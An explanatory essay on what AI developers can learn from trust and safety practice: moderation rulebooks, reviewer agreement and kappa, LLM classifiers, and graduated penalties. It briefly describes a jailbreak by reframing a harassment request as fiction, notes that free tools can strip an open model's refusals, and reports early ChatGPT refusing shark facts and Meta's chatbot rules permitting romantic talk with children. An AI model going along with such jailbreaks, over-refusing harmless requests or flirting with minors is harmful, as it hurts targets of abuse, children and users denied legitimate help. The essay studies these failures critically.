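# Trust and safety practice and what AI safety research has overlooked in it

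## Trust and safety work and model behavior policy

Trust and safety is the part of an online service that handles unwanted or harmful content and behavior by its users. Its staff write the service's rules, build tools to find violations, review cases, penalize accounts and deal with the police. The best-known part of the work is content moderation, which means deciding what happens to a particular post, message or image under those rules. But marketplaces, dating apps and makers of location trackers need trust and safety teams too, and Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that most people in the profession are not content moderators. Some scholars use the same phrase for the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others, often with products that work as designed, as when someone uses a messaging app to threaten a stranger's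 family.

Companies that build AI models now face much of the same work as trust and safety teams. When a user asks a chatbot to write a scam email or find out where a former partner lives, the developer must already have decided what the model should do. A developer's model behavior policy consists of its written decisions about what its model should do, refuse or say, together with the training and checks that carry them out. Several people with careers in trust and safety argue that AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, have overlooked what trust and safety workers already know.

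### Who holds the knowledge

Company staff and contractors are the most visible group. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 current or former trust and safety professionals in 2023 and 2024, almost three quarters of whom had worked in the field for ten or more years. They came from political science, social work, psychology, computer science and law, and most of the older ones entered the field by accident. Contractors do much of the repetitive reviewing. Meta has long paid moderators from firms such as Accenture to check posts by hand, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

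Volunteer moderators and community organizers look after particular communities, such as those around a Reddit forum, a set of Wikipedia articles or a fan archive. Many help write the rules they enforce. Robert Peck, a Reddit moderator, has written that no salary would persuade him to moderate the whole site, though he gladly moderates for free in communities whose rules he helped create.

The people who help targets of harassment include helpline staff, advocates at domestic violence organizations, and friends who sit with someone through a week of threats, saving evidence and filing reports. They can't use a platform's internal tools, but they see what happens to a person after the platform has closed the case. The communities that abuse hits hardest also tend to see it first. Sullivan (2023), in *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future*, argues that marginalized communities are always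 the first to learn how people can misuse a product.

The Atlantic Council's *Current State of Trust and Safety* describes a field with little public documentation, whose best practices are held within separate companies. Academic research only partly fills this gap. In *Bridging Theory & Practice*, Knittel and Menking (2024) reviewed 75 scholarly works on online harassment and cyberbullying. Ten dealt with users who help to moderate, and none examined posts that a platform had already taken down. The reviewers also found no sign that researchers who designed new detection tools had consulted the professionals who might use them. Outsiders who want to learn the practice therefore depend heavily on testimony, much of it from people who make their living in the field.

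### From bulletin boards to layoffs

Trust and safety work began before it had that name. Two graduate students at Duke University created Usenet, a network of discussion groups, in 1979, and for years it relied mostly on social norms. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) describes how readers filtered out people they disliked with a personal "killfile" and voted on new groups, which needed a two-thirds majority and at least 100 more votes for than against. Administrators followed a strong norm against cancelling other people's messages, even when one user's software posted about 100 messages a day denying the Armenian genocide. In September 1993 the internet provider AOL began giving Usenet access to millions of newcomers unfamiliar with its norms. Soon afterwards a law firm advertised in 5,500 groups, and some administrators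 abandoned the norm against interfering and began blocking spammers.

LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world, developed formal government in a different way. Its programmers announced in early 1993 that they would stop settling disputes among users. That March, a user known as Mr. Bungle ran code that made other people's characters perform sexual acts without their consent. After a long debate on the mailing list, a programmer deleted the account. The users then built a system of petitions and mediation, and by 1996 they had passed 44 petitions that changed how LambdaMOO worked. On the dial-up bulletin boards of the same period, the operator held all the power but had to use it with some care, because unhappy callers could dial a different board.

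Commercial websites dropped most of this. Zuckerman helped found Tripod, which gave away free homepages, and wrote its terms of service in late 1995. The "abuse" team that enforced them was part of customer service. When users uploaded child sexual abuse material, the FBI asked Tripod not to email it, so an employee periodically drove floppy disks 150 miles to the nearest field office. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci give several reasons such companies did not let users govern themselves: sites were growing by thousands of people a day, investors wanted proof that a small team could cope, and lawyers worried about liability. In 1996 the US Congress reduced the legal risk with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields services from liability for what their users post and leaves them free to moderate it.

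The term "trust and safety" came from eBay, which announced a program by that name in 1999 and later put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a fraud-detection team. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, argues from company documents that the phrase helped eBay justify central control to users who thought they had joined a self-governing community, and that other large platforms then copied the model. According to *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (Citron and Waldman, 2026), the biggest social media companies had hundreds of employees and thousands of contractors doing this work by the mid-2010s.

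Several public failures followed. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica misused Facebook users' data, Russian operatives used social media to interfere in the 2016 US election, and people in Myanmar used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya minority. Companies responded by hiring more staff and explaining their practices more. In 2018, trust and safety teams discussed their methods at the first Content Moderation at Scale conferences, and Facebook and YouTube published their first reports on how they enforced their rules. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) launched in 2020, and an academic journal launched in 2021. By 2025, the field had an international standard based on the framework of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body.

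Companies were already cutting the teams by then. Elon Musk began the trend after buying Twitter in late 2022. In July 2026, TikTok made its second round of trust and safety cuts in two years, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). AI is now taking over much of the reviewing. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI already did half of Meta's content review in June. Meta employees have since described "skeleton teams" and software that misses nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Meta replies that its newer systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people and catch 10 percent more violations. Both accounts could be right, since an average across all of Meta's content could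 hide a worse record in smaller languages. Citron and Waldman think the field is changing more than dying, with paperwork for regulators replacing the broader effort to keep services healthy.

### How an AI developer governs behavior

Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for Stanford's trust and safety course, describes the sequence that the large AI developers follow, with some variation. It starts with a model specification, a document that sets out how the developer wants its model to behave. Published examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

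Developers next train the model. They filter some dangerous material out of the text it learns from, then show it examples of good answers. After that, they usually train it on preferences. In the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers score well. Anthropic replaces much of the human comparison with an AI system that judges answers against the constitution. This spares people from reading a lot of vile text, but the trained model will inherit any blind spot in the constitution or the judging system. The model therefore learns a written rule mainly from many examples, and no employee looks the rule up when a user asks a question.

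Before release, developers red-team the system, testing it as an adversary would. Once the model is in use, classifiers (programs that sort content into categories, such as violating or not violating) check what users type and what the model writes back. According to Stamos, OpenAI devotes up to 16 percent of the computing power that runs its models to another model that applies safety policies in real time. Developers also limit how fast a customer can send requests, watch for patterns of bulk misuse, and retrain on what they find. They sometimes loosen restrictions too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each done so for weapons-related topics after finding that the restrictions blocked legitimate work.

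A separate usage policy lists what customers may not use the model for, and the developer enforces it by warning customers or by restricting or closing their accounts. All of these measures depend on the developer running the model on its own machines. When a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can run a copy at home. The model's training is then the only safeguard against harmful answers, and Stamos notes that free tools can, within minutes, remove a model's tendency to refuse.

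### One harmful post and one harmful request

Suppose a man wants to frighten a former partner off the internet, so he posts her home address on a social network and suggests that someone visit her.

A classifier scores the post as it goes up. The post contains no slurs or explicit threat, so it gets a low score and appears. She reports it, and a reviewer checks it against the written rule on private information and removes it. In milder cases, as TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety* explains, the platform could add a warning or a label, show the post to fewer people, or block some of the account's features. The man also gets a penalty, which he can appeal. Many services use graduated penalties, which increase from a warning to a suspension to a ban as violations repeat or get worse. If the reviewer thinks that somebody may really turn up at the house, the case needs escalation to someone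 with more expertise or authority, and perhaps to the police. If the man is banned, he may come back under a new name, which trust and safety staff call ban evasion. Later, analysts may randomly sample what users saw that month to estimate the prevalence of this kind of abuse, which is the share of all views that contained it.

Suppose he then asks a chatbot for forty threatening messages to her, each in a different voice, to send from forty accounts. A classifier scores this request too, and may block it before the model answers. If the request gets through, the model's training should lead it to refuse. Here the model fills the role of the platform's reviewer, and the model specification corresponds to the reviewer's rulebook. A second classifier checks whatever the model writes. The man may try again, saying the messages are for a novel. If that works, he has found a jailbreak, an input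 that makes a model break its behavior policy. The developer then has the platform's old problem of users who study the rules to get around them.

The developer decides separately, under its usage policy, what happens to his account. A model can refuse a request while the account stays open. It can also answer a hundred requests that look harmless individually and are recognizable as a harassment campaign only when someone reads them together. From here the two processes are similar again, with penalties, appeals, escalation and new accounts after a ban. But the woman never sees the conversation, so she cannot report it, and the developer has to find the abuse some other way.

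### The claim in two strengths

The weak version of the claim is that AI safety researchers rarely draw on this experience. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, writes that the two communities mostly hold their conversations in parallel. In Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer's podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (2025), David Sullivan, who directs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, says that within AI companies, the people who work on catastrophic risk, those who work on bias and accountability, and the trust and safety teams do not talk to each other enough. Stamos writes more bluntly in lecture slides that trust and safety has decades of experience with problems that AI safety "is just discovering."

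The strong version of the claim is that trust and safety lessons would have prevented failures that have already happened. Vykhrest comes close to saying this by calling recent lapses "seemingly foreseeable," including Meta's policy that let chatbots have romantic conversations with children, and by saying that the companion service Character.AI should have learned to build in safety several versions earlier.

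All three have a stake in the answer. Vykhrest worked on safety at TikTok and Rockstar Games, Sullivan's organization wrote the framework behind the international standard, and Stamos teaches the subject. They are reliable sources on how companies do this work, but less reliable on what AI researchers have read.

The two versions need different evidence. Citations, hiring and conference programs could largely settle the weak one. The strong one requires that a suitable practice existed, that it works, and that the developer didn't use it because nobody there knew about it. The last condition is hard to establish. Meta, for example, had run one of the world's largest trust and safety operations for years before its chatbot policy leaked, so it may already have employed people who knew of a better practice.

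## Writing rules that different reviewers apply the same way

In Facebook's early years, its moderators worked from about a page of internal guidance. Dave Willner, who later rewrote it, remembers a list of things to delete, such as "Hitler and naked people," with no explanation. Charlotte Willner, who moderated there before he did, says most of her training came down to "Feel bad? Take it down." YouTube started similarly. In mid-2006, a team of ten worked around the clock from a one-page list that covered animal abuse, blood, nudity and pornography.

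Gut feeling works fairly well when reviewers resemble each other. Most of Facebook's first moderators were recent graduates in California, much like the site's users at the time. Then the site spread around the world, and in 2010 an outsourcing partner began reviewing posts in Hyderabad, India. Willner argued that under the old approach, forty college students told to delete all racist speech wouldn't agree about what is racist. In 2009 he wrote most of a new rulebook, which had about 15,000 words and later grew to more than eighty pages.

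Lawyers would call the early guidance a standard and the later guidance a rule. "Don't drive too fast" is a standard, and a limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule. A standard can fit unusual cases, but two police officers may apply it differently. A rule is easier to enforce and predict, but it catches the harmless driver on an empty road and misses the one doing 60 in fog. Willner described his job as a kind of technical writing. He said moderators can't reliably delete photos of ugly clothes, but they can delete photos with orange hats in them. However, that rule would apply to orange hats whether or not they are ugly, and would miss other ugly clothes.

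### How a rule gets revised

Policy staff start with a broad principle, turn it into criteria a reviewer can observe, add exceptions, and test the rule on hard cases. Then they measure how often reviewers disagree, revise the text, and repeat the process.

Facebook's rule on threats went through the first few steps. The principle was to remove posts likely to lead to violence. Jud Hoffman, the lawyer who led the policy team, and his colleagues reduced this to four details: time, place, method and target. A post that gave any three counted as a credible threat. In 2012 a moderator at an outsourcing firm leaked that firm's version of the rules, which included worked examples. Under those rules, a threat to stab a named woman at a frat party was credible, but a promise to blow up the planet on New Year's Eve was not. The second arguably has a method, a target and a time, but the drafters had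 also required that a threat be possible to carry out.

Exceptions often follow a mistake. In 2007 YouTube took down an untitled video of a man being brutally beaten. Journalists and protesters then explained that an Egyptian human rights activist had posted it to document police abuse. Nicole Wong, the Google lawyer in charge, had the video restored, and her team wrote another exception to the rule against violence.

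Vague wording left in the final rules tends to cause trouble. The first reviewers in India received a list of observable signs that a picture was too sexual, followed by a catch-all for anything else that felt sexual or pornographic. Within a day or two, Hoffman saw wrong decisions spike because the reviewers were deleting photos of people kissing.

Some harms have no observable signs. Bullying, for example, depends on the history between two people, which a reviewer can't see. Facebook used a substitute rule. If private individuals reported a post about themselves and said they disliked it, moderators took it down. Hoffman was certain that people abused this rule, and he never knew whether it was the right decision.

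Facebook often gave the same post to several reviewers and sent it to a supervisor if their decisions differed. Supervisors also checked random samples of finished work.

### Measuring agreement

The percentage of decisions on which two reviewers agree can be a very misleading measure of consistency. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 posts, each flags 50, and they agree on 950. Their agreement rate is 95%, but each flagged only 25 of the 50 posts that the other flagged.

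| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| First reviewer clears | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Agreement of 95% sounds excellent, but nearly all of it comes from posts that neither reviewer had any reason to flag. If both had picked their 50 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 905. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that agreement could have exceeded chance:

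(0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agreed on everything. In the table, where kappa is 0.47, each reviewer flags only half of the posts that the other flags.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If each reviewer had flagged half of the posts, the same 95% agreement would give a kappa of 0.9. So a team can't fairly compare kappa from a batch of ordinary posts with kappa from a batch of suspected violations. And because kappa measures agreement rather than accuracy, two reviewers who misunderstand a rule in the same way can get a perfect score.

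Willner has since argued that people are bad at this work. Prithvi Iyer's *Transcript* (2024) reproduces a Harvard talk in which Willner described a test at Facebook. Twelve full-time employees who had spent a year reporting child sexual abuse material to the US clearinghouse for such material separately decided what should be reported. They agreed about 40% of the time.

Willner didn't explain how he calculated the 40% figure. It can't be the average agreement between pairs of reviewers, because when twelve people make a yes-or-no choice, even a six-six split leaves 45% of the pairs in agreement. If he meant that all twelve agreed on 40% of the items, then each of them could have given the usual answer about 93% of the time. That error rate is still worrying for material of this kind, but it is far from the "no consensus" he described.

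Willner's account of why reviewers disagree is more useful. They may make a thousand decisions a day, and much of the work is dull. They read the rules, use them a few times, and then work from rough memory until a manager corrects them. When the rules change, they go on remembering the old ones for a while. Many also leave quickly. Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety workers stayed about nine months on average. He thinks a usable policy is five or six pages at most.

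Public policies are often far longer than Willner's limit. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words for the social network Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. At 500 words a page, only Bluesky's policy comes close to that limit. The companies added detail so that reviewers would agree, but the policies became too long for a reviewer to remember.

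Willner concludes that people argue too much about a platform's values and too little about whether its reviewers can carry them out. His example is the dispute over breastfeeding photos around 2010. He says that whether mothers should be able to post them was not a very interesting question, and that the hard part was distinguishing those photos from other nudity consistently across thousands of decisions.

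### The Goebbels quotation

In October 2020, during the US election campaign, a Facebook user shared a quotation and wrongly credited it to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. The quotation recommended appealing to emotion and instinct over intellect, and put tactics above truth. The user added no picture or comment. They later explained that they were comparing Donald Trump's presidency to a fascist regime and, judging by the replies, their friends understood this.

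Facebook removed the post. Its public policy banned praise or support for dangerous individuals, and Goebbels was on its unpublished list of them. Moderators also had an unpublished instruction to treat any quotation from a listed person as support unless the post itself made another purpose clear. They were to ignore the replies when judging this.

That instruction is rather good technical writing, because two reviewers on different continents who don't follow American politics would make the same decision. But they would agree because Facebook had told them to disregard the best evidence of what the user meant.

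The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation decisions, ordered Facebook to restore the post. In its decision, *Nazi quote* (2021), the Board relied on context the moderators had to ignore, including the replies, the user's location and the timing. It also objected that users can't follow a rule they have never seen. It asked Facebook to define "praise" and "support," give examples, and publish the list of dangerous people or at least part of it. The Board conceded that a company working at this scale may sometimes need to remove posts with too little context.

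Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote* records that the company restored the post and, in February 2021, committed to act on the recommendations. Meta's *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023) explains that the company later removed four more posts with a line attributed to Goebbels about repeated lies, and restored them after the Board raised the cases. Meta agreed that none of the four glorified the Nazis. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024), the Board saw the cases as evidence of a continuing failure to distinguish support from neutral or critical speech.

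Moderators who just use their judgment may not reach the same decisions. Yang and Crosier Samuel, students in a Harvard class on AI safety, describe the class trying something like this. Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, showed them a similar post that included a picture of Goebbels. Some students thought it looked like an inspirational quotation and should come down. Others went through the policy word by word and asked whether the post really praised anyone. A few wanted an age limit or a note from other users. After a long debate, the class split nearly evenly, with a slight lean toward leaving the post up. The students weren't trained moderators, but they had far more time than a moderator gets and could consider any context they liked.

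### Rules and judgment in model specifications

A developer writing a model specification faces the same choice between rules and standards. Like a moderation rulebook, OpenAI's Model Spec illustrates many of its principles with sample requests and better and worse answers. It also ranks instructions, so that OpenAI's rules override those of a business building on the model, which in turn usually override the user's. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgment. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to build weapons that could kill large numbers of people. For most other matters, Anthropic explains its reasons and expects the model to weigh the circumstances. The company grants that rules are more predictable and harder to argue around. But it says that they fail in situations nobody foresaw, and that training a model to follow a rule where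 it helps no one could teach the model bad habits that carry over to other situations.

Anthropic can arguably rely on standards even though Facebook couldn't. Facebook gave up on them because its reviewers were many different people. All copies of a model have had the same training, so they might apply a phrase like "gratuitous violence" fairly uniformly across millions of conversations.

This argument has limits, though. A model may respond differently when a user rewords the same request, and people or another AI system must still decide which examples the model will learn from. In Iyer's transcript, Willner, who had by then run trust and safety at OpenAI, says that this brings all the old classification problems into AI training. He recalls that when ChatGPT first launched, it refused to give facts about sharks because it had been trained to avoid violence. The principle was sound, but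 the model had learned something much broader from the examples, which is the same problem moderators had with the kissing photos.

Another difference is who settles a doubtful case. A platform's reviewer can send it to a supervisor, who can ask the policy team, and at Meta a very few cases reach the Oversight Board. A chatbot has to answer within seconds. If it misreads the specification, the developer may correct the text or the training, but only after the conversation has ended. Outsiders also have little say in usage policies. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them and the startup Reka had 15. The developers alone decided what counted as acceptable, and they rarely explained how they enforced their policies.

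The Harvard class also ran a small experiment on principles and rules. Hugh Van Deventer tested how often a small open model and a version of it with extra safety training refused harmless requests under different standing instructions: none; a one-line request to be honest, helpful and harmless; eight principles; thirty rules; and combinations of these. The models tended to refuse more with little or no instruction, but Yang and Crosier Samuel report that the choice of instructions mattered much less than the training. A developer probably can't make its specification effective just by pasting it in front of each conversation.

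### Language models that read the policy

For checking content, however, including the written policy in a language model's input works surprisingly well. Older classifiers learned from thousands of past decisions, so when a platform changed a rule, its staff had to relabel examples and retrain the classifier. Willner says that within a week or two of getting GPT-4, he and a few engineers had it matching his own decisions more than 90% of the time. Like any raw percentage, this figure needs caution, because a very poor classifier could also have exceeded 90% if few of his test items broke the rules.

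The practical gain is speed, because a policy writer can change a sentence and see the effect on a set of test cases the same day, without waiting for retraining. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, reports taking about an hour to build a classifier for requests to undress real people in photos. His company, Zentropi, develops the tool he used, and he had not yet tried the classifier on a second set of examples. He says drafting a clear policy is now the slow step. He also accepts that the method may fail for very subjective categories, such as whether something "feels creepy."

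Majumdar and colleagues provide a more independent test. They collected 4,000 posts from Bluesky in four equal groups: random posts, posts Bluesky had labeled as harmful, unlabeled posts that closely resembled the labeled ones, and posts from verified organizations such as news outlets and universities. Two of the researchers judged every post under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then gave several AI models the policy in stages. They started with only the definitions of each category, then added the reasons behind the policy, the detailed rules and exceptions, or both.

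They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that were violations with the share of violations that were flagged. On the random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the full policy, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only 2.7% of those posts were violations, so the comparison depends on about 27 posts. Gemini found roughly 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others. Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none. Gemini's F1 score is nearly three times higher, but a platform that worries about silencing people might not consider its results that much better.

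The detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. So their main effect was to stop the models from flagging harmless posts, which is what moderation teams use exceptions for.

The researchers also tried replacing the detailed rules with past decisions, showing the models ten typical examples of each category. Gemini did about as well as with the rules, with an F1 of 0.59, but the method cost 2.7 times as much. When the researchers instead chose the past cases most similar to each new post, the models flagged too many posts.

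Meta trained Llama Guard to spot unsafe prompts and answers according to a fixed list of harms. On the random posts, it scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Training on one company's categories seems to have made it worse at applying anyone else's. Llama Guard was built for chatbots, so these scores don't show that it does its intended job badly.

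How well people agreed depended on which posts they were judging. The two human reviewers reached a kappa of 0.813 across the whole collection, but that included 1,000 posts from organizations that almost never post anything harmful. Majumdar and colleagues then took posts that two of the AI models had labeled differently and asked two people which model's label was better. Their kappa was only 0.27. One of these posts used a crude sexual insult against Christ, which one model labeled as intolerance and the other as rude. None of the human labelers were professional moderators, who might have agreed more often. But the written policy may not settle how some of these posts should be labeled.

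The two models that the researchers examined most closely also never cited 40% of the policy's 177 rules when explaining their decisions. That sounds like Willner's reviewers, who stop consulting the rulebook, but many of the uncited rules may not have applied to the posts.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) object to the method on different grounds in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, a position paper without an experiment. They argue that moderators not only apply written rules but also discuss hard cases, hear appeals and notice when a group's norms change. A platform's instructions also rank below those of the company that made the model, and the two may conflict. Staff may begin to write rules for whatever the model can interpret, and volunteers who moderate their own communities may lose touch with how their rules work in practice. The authors want models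 to assist people and leave decisions to those who can be held accountable for them.

### Meta's chatbot rulebook

In August 2025 the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz revealed Meta's internal standards for its chatbots. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Like a mature moderation rulebook, it made fine distinctions and used paired examples. If a user asked for a picture of children fighting, an image of a boy punching a girl in the face was acceptable, but one of a girl impaling another was not. If a user asked for Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the model could instead show her holding an enormous fish.

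Meta's rules for its chatbots were just as precise, and they allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. A bot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of them was a masterpiece, as long as it did not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The rules banned hate speech, but an exception allowed the bot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

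Meta removed the passages on children after Horwitz asked about them. A spokesman called the passages mistaken and inconsistent with the company's policies, and admitted that enforcement had been uneven. The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta later stopped its chatbots from discussing self-harm or having romantic conversations with teenagers.

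This is hard to reconcile with Willner's view that values are the easy part. Contractors could have agreed perfectly on how to apply the line at age 13, and applying it more faithfully would have made the chatbot worse. Meta also had long experience in moderation, so inexperience doesn't explain the failure.

Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, points out in Horwitz's report that allowing a user to post troubling content is different from producing it yourself. A platform has reason to tolerate a lot of ugly speech because removing it silences someone, but that reason is much weaker when the company's own product generates the speech. If Meta's drafters relied on experience from its social networks to decide where to draw the line, that experience may have misled them.

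### Harm that no rule describes

Ravi Iyer, a former Meta researcher who now works on technology design at the University of Southern California, has a more basic objection. He argues that companies will never capture all harm by adding definitions, because people can do a lot of damage without breaking any rule. He would focus more on product design and on what users say has happened to them.

Meta's own records offer some support for this. In the fall of 2024, police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Staff found that 23% broke Meta's rules. The other 77% broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter," according to an internal presentation that Reuters obtained and that appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. That 77% included ads for fake concert tickets and job offers from people pretending to represent large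 technology companies.

But a rule against selling fake concert tickets isn't hard to write. Meta earned billions of dollars a year from ads it suspected were scams, and the same documents describe limits on how much revenue the enforcement team could give up. The gap in Singapore may therefore have more to do with what Meta was willing to ban than with the difficulty of defining a scam. Bullying supports Iyer's argument better, since Facebook tried to define it and had to settle for a substitute.

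Even if Iyer is right, a company still needs reviewers who agree with one another. Telling them to enforce the spirit of the policy would bring back the standard "Feel bad? Take it down," this time applied by contractors in many countries. Users would have little basis for an appeal, and the company would find it harder to tell what effect its rule changes had. If a second reviewer confirms only half of what the first one flags, a drop in removals after a new rule might reflect less fraud or just different people on shift.

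## Warnings, strikes, bans and appeals

Once a classifier or a reviewer has found a violation, the service has to decide what happens to the person responsible. Most large platforms use graduated penalties. The system on YouTube's help page is fairly typical:

1. YouTube removes the video and emails the channel's owner. The email identifies the video and the policy it broke, and explains the effect on the channel and the owner's options.
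2. A first violation usually brings only a warning. If the owner takes a short course on the policy, the warning expires after 90 days.
3. The next violation brings a strike, which stops the owner from uploading or streaming for a week. The strike stays on the channel for 90 days.
4. A second strike within that period stops the owner from posting for two weeks.
5. A third strike within the same 90 days can end the channel permanently.

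Creators used to get only one warning in the lifetime of a channel, but since the change described in YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, they can get one for each policy they break. The one-week upload ban starts only when the owner acknowledges the strike, so nobody can serve the penalty without noticing it. Deleting the video doesn't remove the strike, but owners can appeal if they think YouTube made a mistake.

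Platforms skip these steps for some severe offenses, where a second chance would put somebody else at risk. YouTube may close a channel after one case of severe abuse, and Meta may disable an account after a single post of child sexual exploitation. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company gives no strike for most violating posts more than 90 days old, but the limit for severe violations is four years. Warnings also make little sense for accounts that exist only to cause trouble, and Wikipedia's administrators block those indefinitely.

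### Why penalties start small

The best-known argument for mild first penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she studied farmers, herders and fishers who had shared water, pasture or fishing grounds for generations without exhausting them. In the groups that lasted, the penalty for a first offense was usually very small, and penalties grew with repetition and seriousness. Ostrom reasoned that almost anyone may break a rule by mistake or in an emergency. A small fine reminds such people that others are watching, while a heavy one makes them resentful and less willing to cooperate. But the people who imposed these fines belonged to the group or answered to it, unlike those who impose penalties on most platforms.

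Sara Kiesler, Robert Kraut, Paul Resnick and Aniket Kittur applied the idea to online communities in a 2012 book chapter. They argued that users see graduated penalties as more legitimate and so respond better to them. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of a Reddit debating forum, uses this claim as one reason to expect people to break fewer rules after moderators remove their comments.

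Wikipedia has one of the gentlest systems. Its editors use standard warnings numbered from one to four. They assume the person meant well in the first, drop that assumption in the second, and tell the person to stop in the third. The fourth is a final warning before a block. Under Wikipedia's policy, editors are blocked to prevent disruption, not to punish them. The median temporary block lasts one day.

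Facebook changed its penalty system in 2023. It had been quick to block users from posting, sometimes for 30 days, which users called "Facebook jail." The Oversight Board had objected that its penalties could be disproportionate and opaque. *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) gave examples of people the old system might penalize, such as someone who jokes about "kidnapping" a friend for dinner or posts a friend's address for a party. Under the new system, restrictions typically begin at the seventh violation, though more serious offenses still bring immediate penalties. Bickert, then Meta's head of content policy, added that long blocks had made persistent offenders harder to identify. Users couldn't break the rules again while they were blocked from posting, so some of these offenders stayed on the site longer.

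This leniency harms the people who read the first six posts. Meta expected no material effect on prevalence because it would keep removing the same content. That would be right only if the old blocks had prevented few violations, and Meta published no figures on this.

### Whether people stop after a warning

Platforms report encouraging numbers on repeat violations. According to YouTube's *Making our strikes system clear and consistent*, 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second. Bickert reported that nearly 80% of Facebook users with few strikes didn't break the rules again within 60 days.

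Neither figure shows that the penalty changed anyone's behavior, because neither company reported what similar people did without one. Many people who break a rule once would never have done it again anyway. People who abandon their accounts or break rules again without being caught also count as successes. YouTube also reported that 98% of its users never break the rules, which makes the 94% much less impressive. A person with one strike was about three times as likely to get another as the average user was to break a rule at all (6% against 2%). People who have broken a rule once are more likely than others to break one again, so this difference doesn't mean that strikes make people worse.

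Departures can be a large part of the total. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members*, followed 6,026 Wikipedia editors after their first temporary block. All had been active for at least a month, and their offenses were things like personal attacks and edit wars, not spam. Within six months, administrators had blocked 38.5% of them again, and 30% had stopped taking part in discussions. (The paper's introduction gives 18% for repeat offenses, apparently for a narrower group of "established members.")

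People blocked for longer than a day reoffended as often as those given shorter blocks, but more of them left within a month (30% against 24%). The longer blocks could still have prevented some offenses if administrators gave them to worse offenders, who would otherwise have reoffended more often.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) dealt with most of these problems by using the thresholds in Facebook's own moderation system. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule on violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold, and above a higher threshold it deleted them and warned the commenter. Comments that score just below and just above the higher threshold are nearly identical, but Facebook is much more likely to delete those above it. Comparing the people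 who wrote them is therefore close to running a randomized trial.

The threshold wasn't absolute. Facebook deleted some comments below it because users had reported them, and left up some above it. The researchers therefore divided the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion:

effect of deletion = (change in later violations) / (change in the share of comments deleted)

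For example, if crossing the threshold raised the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points and later violations fell by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

The data covered 412 million comments by adults in the United States. For people with no recent violations, deletion with a warning reduced violations over the next seven days by about 0.12 per person, or about half the average of 0.23 among people just below the threshold. Those who were warned also posted less at first, but this effect faded within a few weeks, while the drop in violations lasted for at least the 28 days studied. For repeat offenders, who also lost the ability to post for a day, the reduction in the first week was about the same.

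This is the best evidence that a warning can change behavior, but it applies only to borderline comments, not the worst ones. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also counted only violations that Facebook hid or deleted, so someone who learned to phrase threats less obviously would appear to have reformed. One author worked at Meta.

Hiding comments had no measurable effect on their authors. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reached a similar result in two randomized trials with 200,000 users of the neighborhood network Nextdoor. Hiding a comment may still protect the people who would have read it, but offenders are unlikely to learn anything from a penalty they don't notice.

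### Explanations and fairness

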